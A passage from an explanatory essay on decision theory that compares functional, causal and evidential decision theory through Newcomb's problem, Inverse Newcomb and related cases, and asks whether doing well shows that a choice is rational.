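They do the same thing in front of the boxes, but Carl expects $980,000 more. Neither can change that now, because the difference comes from what each would do in Newcomb's problem. One commenter on the post suggests that Inverse Newcomb is equivalent to a story in which Omega scans your brain, hands you $1,001,000 if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or $1,000 if you would not, and flies away. The post's author agrees, and regrets calling it a problem rather than a scenario. The story omits one small decision, since somebody who faces the boxes can still decline the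 $1,000 in box A, the only money her present choice controls. What followers of the two theories do in Inverse Newcomb doesn't settle whether it is a fair test of those theories.

A reader asked Schwarz whether a follower of FDT wouldn't simply commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and both in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz replied that of course everyone would take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. He agrees with FDT's defenders that people should do so, and his complaint is about the payoffs they receive.

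### When the prediction depends on the choice only in part

So far the prediction has either been about the present choice or had nothing to do with it. Intermediate cases are easy to calculate if the agent can put a number on the dependence. Let r be the probability that the prediction tracks her present decision, meaning that the predictor fills box B if her function outputs "one box" and leaves it empty if her function outputs "both boxes". Otherwise, the contents are independent of this decision, and B is full with some probability q. The two acts are then worth:

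- One box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × q × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: (1 − r) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The term with q is the same in both lines, so the agent doesn't need to know q. One-boxing is better by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive only if r is above 0.1%. In general, one-boxing is better only if r exceeds the amount in box A divided by the amount in box B. If box A held $500,000, Fiona would take both boxes unless r was above 50%.

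The calculation considers two cases, one where the prediction tracks the decision and one where it does not. Soares divides his argument about the hitchhiker the same way in *notes on can you control the past*, his exchange with Carlsmith.

This threshold is equivalent to an earlier one. If the predictor tracks the decision 0.1% of the time and is otherwise as likely to be right as wrong, it is right 50.05% of the time, which is the accuracy at which Eve switches from two boxes to one. Under the same assumption, a predictor that is right 99% of the time has an r of 98%.

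Without that assumption, a predictor's record of accuracy is little evidence about r. Suppose that 99% of the people in a town take one box, and a predictor fills box B for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but r is zero, so Fiona should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Sorting the record by choice would reveal that the predictor was wrong about everyone who took both boxes. But sorting doesn't always expose the problem. A predictor that bases its predictions on nationality can do better than chance with both one-boxers and two-boxers, and its r may still be zero.

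The threshold also applies when Fiona is unsure which of her choices the predictor modelled. Suppose she sees that box B is full, is 99% sure that the prediction was about the standard problem, and gives the remaining 1% to the predictor following Drescher's rule. She should then leave the $1,000.

### When one line of reasoning settles both choices

Fiona can take one box when B is closed and both when the boxes are open only if she can vary one output without varying the other. She works out both answers with the same theory, and perhaps with many of the same thoughts. If a single line of reasoning settles both choices, she must do the same in each, which rules out two rows of the table. She can then have $990,000 by taking one box in both situations or $11,000 by taking both boxes in both, so she should leave the $1,000 even when the boxes are open.

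Some agents are in this position. For example, a crude program might read the amounts of money in the boxes but ignore the sentence that explains the predictor's rule. It would return the same act in both problems because its input would be the same. A programmer who had to choose whether it returns "one box" or "both boxes" should choose "one box". Fiona's function does read the rule, so its input differs between the two problems.

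Even so, the two outputs may depend on a common step, such as a conclusion about how prediction works. In a graph, this step would be a node with an arrow to each output. When Fiona uses "do" to set her output for the open boxes, she doesn't follow the arrow back to the common step. Her output for the closed box therefore stays the same, and she takes both boxes.

A critic could point out that Carl does just this in the standard problem, when he sets his act and doesn't follow the arrow back to his decision function. Fiona objects that he should set the function's output instead, but the critic can ask why she should stop there and not set the common step behind her two outputs. FDT's formula specifies that she sets the function's output for the present input, but the critic is asking for a reason to accept this.

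The best reason for choosing Fiona's two outputs separately is that, if they really can differ, this lets her have the $991,000 policy, while choosing the common step might force her to give the same answer twice. An updateless agent who compares complete policies would find the $991,000 policy without any argument about levels. If the outputs can't differ, that policy was never available to her. The disagreement is therefore a factual one about whether she can carry out a rule that distinguishes the two situations.

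An example in Soares's notes helps show how two pieces of reasoning can share a step without every change to one changing the other. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and places a bet based on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to test whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking 7. Soares says it would be odd to call the longer calculation the cause of the bet. The dependence is also one-sided. Supposing that 7 divides 1331 affects the longer test, because the number could not then be prime. But 1331 is 11 × 11 × 11, so someone who supposes that it is prime has to change the result for 11 and can keep the result for 7. Similarly, Fiona may work out what she would do with a closed box while thinking about the open ones, and imagining a different conclusion about the open boxes need not change that earlier step.

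People have less reason to trust that their choices with B open and with B closed are separate. Someone who takes both open boxes because she can never resist free money would probably have taken both with B closed, and a predictor who modelled her in the standard problem would have noticed this. Let k be the probability that her choice with B closed would change along with her choice now. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 and costs her k × $980,000 in expectation, so she should take only box B if k is above 1/980. Logical decision theorists have no rule for working out k, just as they have none for deciding how closely a crude predictor's model resembles the agent.

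Two choices can also be connected through their payoffs. A commenter on the post about Inverse Newcomb says that an FDT agent who knew she had to win the inverse game, and who placed no value on winning the regular one, would take both boxes in the regular one. The same can happen when she values both. Suppose Fiona knows that she will play the standard game and then the inverse game, and that the second predictor models the choice she makes in the first game, including her knowledge of what comes next. Her output in the first game now affects both of the boxes labelled B:

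- One box in the first game: $990,000 + $11,000 = $1,001,000.
- Both boxes in the first game: $11,000 + $991,000 = $1,002,000.

So Fiona takes both boxes in the standard game as well. If there were less than about a 99.9% chance of the second game taking place, one box would be better. She also takes one box there if the second predictor modelled her in an ordinary Newcomb's problem with nothing to follow, because it then evaluated her function on a different input.

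### What the labels contribute

The names of the acts don't affect these calculations, because Fiona's formula contains only her beliefs, the graph, her observations and the value of each outcome. Suppose the predictor calls taking only box B "blue" and taking both boxes "green". Fiona's sums are the same as before, and she chooses blue. Now suppose everyone swaps the usual names, so that "two-boxing" means taking only box B. The predictor's rule becomes "fill B for those who will two-box", and Fiona two-boxes and still gets the million. Renaming the acts could change the choice of an agent who picked whichever act came first in the alphabet.

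Swapping the names only in the predictor's rule would change the problem. The predictor would then fill box B for people who take both boxes in the changed problem. Taking both would be worth $991,000 and taking only B would be worth $10,000, so Fiona would take both. The prediction would depend on her present decision just as much as it does in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor would reward taking both.

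Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar test to a whole problem by renaming the parts of Newcomb's problem to turn it into the smoking lesion. The agent's predisposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes cancer, an empty box becomes death, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. Eve's probabilities and Carl's causal graph stay the same apart from the names, but Fiona needs a new graph, because the lesion did not evaluate her function. If a strange disease did evaluate her function, and usually killed the people whose function would output "smoke", she could keep her old graph with the new names. She would then refrain from smoking, for the same reason that she takes one box.

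Calling FDT agents "one-boxers" obscures the cases in which they take both boxes. Schwarz uses the term, and the post on Inverse Newcomb describes them as having "a pre-commitment to being one-boxers". The word accurately summarizes what Fiona does in the standard and transparent problems, but it would be a bad reason for her to take one box. If she took one box because she considered herself a one-boxer, she would give up $1,000 for nothing when a coin toss had decided what was in box B, when the prediction was about a different choice, and in Inverse Newcomb. She would give up $981,000 if the predictor filled box B for people who take both.

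## Whether doing well shows that a choice is rational

Fiona, who follows FDT, earns far more than Carl in Newcomb's problem, and far more than either Carl or Eve when both boxes are visible. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is evidence that she chooses rationally. They give three arguments for leaving a visible $1,000 behind. The first is that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to doing so beforehand if they could. The second is that a rational agent should never pay to avoid information, and the third is that FDT agents end up with more. They give the third the most weight, because nobody would recommend making commitments or avoiding information if the agent gained nothing by it.

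### Committing and deciding

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem, few of the students who took one box reasoned as EDT does. They said that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to fill box B, and many agreed that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit to one box if she hears about the game before the predictor examines her and is able to commit. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Commitments take foresight and may cost money. An FDT agent avoids the need for foresight and the expense by doing what she would have committed herself to do.

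Schwarz replies that binding oneself to an act is different from deciding on it. An agent who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without considering what she knows or wants by then. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, but Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally decide to do so while standing in front of the boxes. If he is right, the benefits of binding do not show that one-boxing is a good choice for someone who can still take either option.

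A causal theorist can also explain, without accusing Carl of inconsistency, why he would pay to commit himself. Committing early causes the predictor to fill box B, which a later choice cannot do. Carl's preferences stay the same throughout, since he would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000 both before the game and during it. In this he differs from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted.

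Yudkowsky rejects this defence. Someone who decides at the last minute to take one box gets the same million as someone who committed the day before, because the predictor foresees both. If the time of the decision makes no difference to what an agent receives, he thinks, she should not need to pay to decide early. A causal theorist answers that only the early committer brought about the million. Yudkowsky admits that this is the original disagreement in another form. The argument from commitment is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that a late choice can count as securing the million.

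According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that the best plan and the best later act may differ, and see nothing irrational in that. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for methods that our best theory endorses. They say a theory that advises its followers to stop using it as soon as possible is a weak candidate for that role. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill avoids the conflict by applying CDT separately to acts and to kinds of people. He says that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can recognize cooperators and offer them better opportunities. This is consistent, but it means that the right sort of person sometimes performs the wrong act.

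Commitment also causes trouble for EDT in a problem where it causes none for CDT. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment in which subjects drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. After drinking her soda, Eve values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit herself before drinking, she would choose vanilla, because a choice made then is no evidence about which soda she will get, and vanilla is worth $501,000 against $500,000 for chocolate. Carl and Fiona choose vanilla whether they decide before or after drinking.

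### Paying not to know

Suppose Eve can put on a blindfold before she sees the transparent boxes, and the predictor will foresee whether she does and what she will then choose. Without the blindfold, she takes both boxes and averages $11,000. With it, she takes one and averages $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, since she can ignore information that is no use to her.

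Carl would not buy the blindfold, because he takes both boxes with or without it. So in this problem, the argument from information counts only against EDT.

Eve can reply that people sometimes have good reason not to know things. A hostage is safer if she has not seen her captor's face, because he expects her to identify him to the police if she can. In the same way, Eve loses the million because the predictor foresees what she would do if she saw a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a hostage who could be relied on to keep silent could look safely, just as Fiona can look at the boxes. But then the argument from information is much the same as the argument from commitment, since both are arguments for being someone who predictably resists a later temptation.

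Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. Fiona too would pay for a blindfold if a predictor filled box B only for people who did not look, but she would be paying to avoid the act of looking, not the information. The claim is less secure for facts an agent can calculate. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can calculate the prediction. If she is not logically updateless and would treat the prediction as settled once she had calculated it, she would gain by paying someone to take her computer away.

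### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

The third argument is that followers of FDT end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that supporters of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children learned the correct theory and did worse.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already answered this kind of argument in 1978. They said that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Joyce developed the reply in 1999 with two characters, Irene, who leaves the $1,000 and is rich, and Rachel, who takes it and is not. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type, meaning that she would like to have had Irene's opportunities. She still thinks that anyone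 in front of the boxes should take the $1,000, whatever their type. Given that the predictor had probably left nothing in the other box, $1,000 was the most she could get.

Yudkowsky points out that Rachel's wish is unusually easy to fulfil. She wishes only to be one of the people who take one box, not to have different genes or even a different theory, and anyone who takes one box is one of those people. Someone with the cancer-causing lesion can envy people without it, but giving up smoking will not make her one of them. Joyce would say that by the time Rachel chooses, her type is as far beyond her control as a lesion, because the predictor has already acted on it. Yudkowsky would say that the predictor acted on the very choice she is making. They are again disagreeing about what depends on her choice, and the amount of money Rachel ends up with does not settle that disagreement.

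Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a foolish theory can make its followers rich in a suitable problem. Their example is a rule that tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Given a choice between "burn the money" and "keep the money", someone who follows the rule burns it. Suppose a reliable predictor pays everyone who follows the rule and fines everyone else. Followers of the rule do very well, but this is no reason to adopt it for other choices.

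They say that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds to the agent's choice, not to how the agent makes it. An alphabetical agent who thinks of the acts as "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" gets the million, because "one-boxing" comes first in the alphabet. Fiona, who calculates, also gets it, and so does someone who takes one box because she dislikes carrying things. In the alphabetical predictor's game, Fiona could perform the same acts as the agents who follow the alphabetical rule and still be fined for her reasons.

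They also argue that "the predictor rewards irrationality" can explain a theory's success only if there are other grounds for thinking the theory irrational. There are such grounds against the alphabetical rule, which fails in most ordinary choices, and against EDT, which gives the wrong answer about smoking in the lesion problem. To dismiss FDT's success this way, a critic must first show that FDT is irrational, which is the question at issue. This demand is fair, but causal theorists can offer the dominance argument and Bomb, a case in which following FDT means burning to death to save $100. Anyone persuaded by either can use Joyce's reply without arguing in a circle.

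Yudkowsky and Soares also have a case in which nobody can blame the predictor for favouring irrational people. It is a version of the Death problem in which Carl can go only to Damascus or Aleppo, and someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets it choose his city, he has a 50% chance of escaping, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to him. Carl refuses. When he imagines going to either city, he holds Death's location fixed, and whatever probability he gives to Death being in Damascus, one of the two cities seems to offer him at least an even chance of survival. The coin therefore looks like a waste of a dollar, even though he knows that without it he will certainly die. (This leaves out a small travel cost, which does not change his answer.)

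Carl gives up a real chance of survival, and Death treats him no worse than anyone else. The case is stronger evidence against CDT than another comparison of one-boxers' and two-boxers' winnings would be. It does not favour FDT over EDT, because Eve would also buy the coin. Schwarz also says most causal theorists deny that CDT gets this kind of problem wrong.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn a similar line between problems by asking what someone would need to know about an agent to work out her payoff:

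| What determines her payoff | Example | Yudkowsky's name |
|---|---|---|
| What she has actually done | Choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill | Action-determined |
| What she decides, including what she is going to decide | Newcomb's problem | Decision-determined |
| How she decides | The alphabetical predictor | Neither |

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but the reverse is not true. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills box B before the agent acts.

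A good record is not enough to show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, and everyone who took vaccine A was ill for only a week. The people who took B may all have had a gene that made it harmful, and people without the gene would recover from it in a day. Yudkowsky therefore looks at the mechanism that produces the payoffs, which must not depend on anything about the agent except her decisions. The predictor who bases predictions on nationality fails this test. Strictly speaking, Nozick's original predictor fails it too, because he leaves box B empty for anyone he expects to toss a coin, even if the toss would have led her to take one box.

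No agent can do better than a follower of CDT on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary agent, Gloria, who does as well as anyone on decision-determined problems. She works out what people who make each decision receive on average, then makes the decision with the highest average. But he built Gloria for that class of problems, so her success there does not by itself show that the class is the right test. A causal theorist can say that agents can fairly be judged only by what they have done, which makes Newcomb's problem unfair. Yudkowsky answers that his larger class uses no extra information about the agent, who makes the same choices in either case. The only difference is that the payoff may depend on a choice before the agent makes it.

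Schwarz raises this point against Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness. If "depends" in that definition means evidential dependence, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT on fair problems. If it means subjunctive dependence, a causal theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz grants that FDT agents do better in many fair problems, though not all, on one reading, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

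Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a further difficulty in defining fairness. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how people act, but Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve might win. Intuitively, the game is unfair to her, and Carl's results should be compared with hers only if he plays against a copy of himself. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to adapt problems to each agent in this way in general, so they have no formal definition of fairness.

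### Whether Inverse Newcomb is fair

Inverse Newcomb is the most obvious test of which problems to exclude. The predictor fills box B for people who would take both boxes in the standard problem, so Fiona earns far less than Carl. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated such a case, in which a mind reader pays people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They set it aside because it punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky's definition also excludes Inverse Newcomb. It allows the payoff to depend only on decisions that the agent faces at some point, and someone who plays only Inverse Newcomb never faces the standard problem.

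Schwarz does not see why Inverse Newcomb should be any less fair than the original. In the original, the predictor favours people disposed to take one box, and in Inverse Newcomb it favours people disposed to take both. A defender of FDT can answer that in the original, the agent acts on the disposition in her present choice, so taking one box gets her the money unless the predictor errs. In Inverse Newcomb, nothing she does with the boxes in front of her would have got her the money.

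*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, the post that introduced Inverse Newcomb, proposes to treat both theories equally by adding up the winnings from the two problems. Carl comes out $1,000 ahead, and the author sees no reason to think that either problem is more likely than the other. One commenter replies that anybody can favour any theory by inventing rewards for hypothetical choices. He suggests a further game in which Omega fills the boxes for people who would take one box in the standard problem, but lets them take both this time. If that game is counted too, Fiona comes out far ahead.

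The sum also assumes that Fiona does not consider the inverse game when she plays the standard one. If she knows that she will play both, and that the second predictor will model the choice she actually makes in the first, the two games form a single decision-determined problem. As the earlier calculation showed, she then takes both boxes each time and earns as much as Carl. She earns less than he does only when the predictor judges her by a game she never plays, or by how she would have played without knowing about the second game.

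But if a payoff may depend only on decisions the agent does face, the transparent Newcomb problem is sometimes unfair too. An agent who finds box B empty is paid according to what she would have done if she had found it full, a choice she never faces. The same is true of the counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads. Defenders of FDT want to count both problems as fair, so they have to let payoffs also depend on choices the agent would have faced if the same problem had gone differently. A commenter on the post suggests that this is why the mugging does not seem like cheating to him, whereas Inverse Newcomb does.

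It then matters what counts as the same problem. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin in front of the agent. On heads she plays the standard game, and on tails she plays the inverse game, with the predictor using its forecast of what she would do on heads. The standard game is now part of the problem even when the coin lands tails. Fiona would take both boxes on tails in any case, so she compares two policies:

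- One box on heads: half of $990,000 plus half of $11,000, or $500,500.
- Both boxes on heads: half of $11,000 plus half of $991,000, or $501,000.

Fiona takes both boxes on heads and again does as well as Carl. So we can draw the line between fair and unfair for Inverse Newcomb, but it depends on which choices the person describing the problem includes. Fiona adapts when the description includes the choice that the predictor modelled and she knows this, but she may lose when it leaves that choice out, and her defenders then call the problem unfair.

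An agent who wants to be rich has to care how often she will meet a problem, even if it is unfair. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly face something like Newcomb's problem, because they judge one another's character when deciding whom to trust, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are uncommon. Schwarz accepts that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people wanted only money or pleasure. But people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, and he suspects that much of the case for FDT depends on ignoring these concerns.

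### Ways of counting the winnings

The two sides can agree about every payoff in a problem and still disagree about who does better. Yudkowsky and Soares's case of mechanical blackmail illustrates this, though they did not intend it to. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts this about someone who will refuse.

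| | Average loss, before anyone knows whether the program will run | Loss once the program is running |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuses | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Fiona refuses to pay because of the first column, even with the blackmail letter in her hand. Carl and Eve pay because of the second. Schwarz grants that FDT agents often do better on average across a population, if everyone is purely selfish. He thinks a better test is to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and CDT agents usually do better on that test. One commenter objects that with a perfect predictor, an FDT agent would never be in the bad situation. Schwarz answers that his predictors can make mistakes. He adds that he cannot prove his test is better.

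MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several tests. They sometimes ask how agents who follow a theory do over their lives, sometimes how they would do if they faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how they do "in expectation", without saying whose expectation or when. He says that which theory makes its followers richest depends on the world they live in. Nobody should want a daughter to follow FDT in a country where people burn its followers at the stake. The most successful people would probably use rough rules of thumb rather than any of these theories, since the theories' calculations are far too long for a human brain.

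He also distinguishes a standard of success from a method for achieving it. A chess player wins by delivering checkmate, but a beginner plays better by following maxims about when to bring out her queen. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts directly, whereas in the argument from wealth FDT is a method to be judged by its results, and a good method need not be a correct standard. If Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets the most expected utility in the classic problems, a causal theorist will say the same of two-boxing, using her own definition of expected utility.

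Abram Demski answers that UDT at least has a precise test, expected utility calculated from the agent's earlier beliefs. UDT passes this test by design for a single agent in a fully specified game. Demski concedes that this doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. MacAskill and Schwarz reject the test itself.

The choice that goes with greater average wealth can also change when nobody's reasoning does. Neal describes a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each of whom has arranged for $1,000,000 to go to the other. Each can cooperate by leaving that payment alone, or defect by secretly cancelling it and taking $1,000 for herself. If embezzlers are paired at random, cooperators average $1,000 less than defectors. But if they come from two groups of equal size, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%, and each is paired with someone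 from her own group, cooperators average $680,000 and defectors $321,000. Neal still recommends defecting, because an embezzler can't choose her group. Fiona would agree if her partner's choice did not depend on her decision function, just as she takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the test more exact by comparing the expected utility an agent would have if an experimenter made her follow each theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much her theory affects the prediction. If it determines the prediction completely, an EDT agent gets $1,000,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. If it has no effect, the CDT agent gets $1,000 more than the EDT agent. With the usual amounts, the EDT agent does better if switching her to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more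 than 0.1 percentage points. An FDT agent who also takes one box would get the same result as the EDT agent if the predictor treated them alike.

The paper notes that a theory that sometimes recommends choosing at random might do even better. For example, if the predictor always forecasts the more likely choice, someone who takes one box 51% of the time and both boxes otherwise will always find box B full and will average $1,000,490.

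Carl can accept all these results and still deny that they show what he should do now that the predictor has left. The same was true of the experiment with randomly assigned decision rules.
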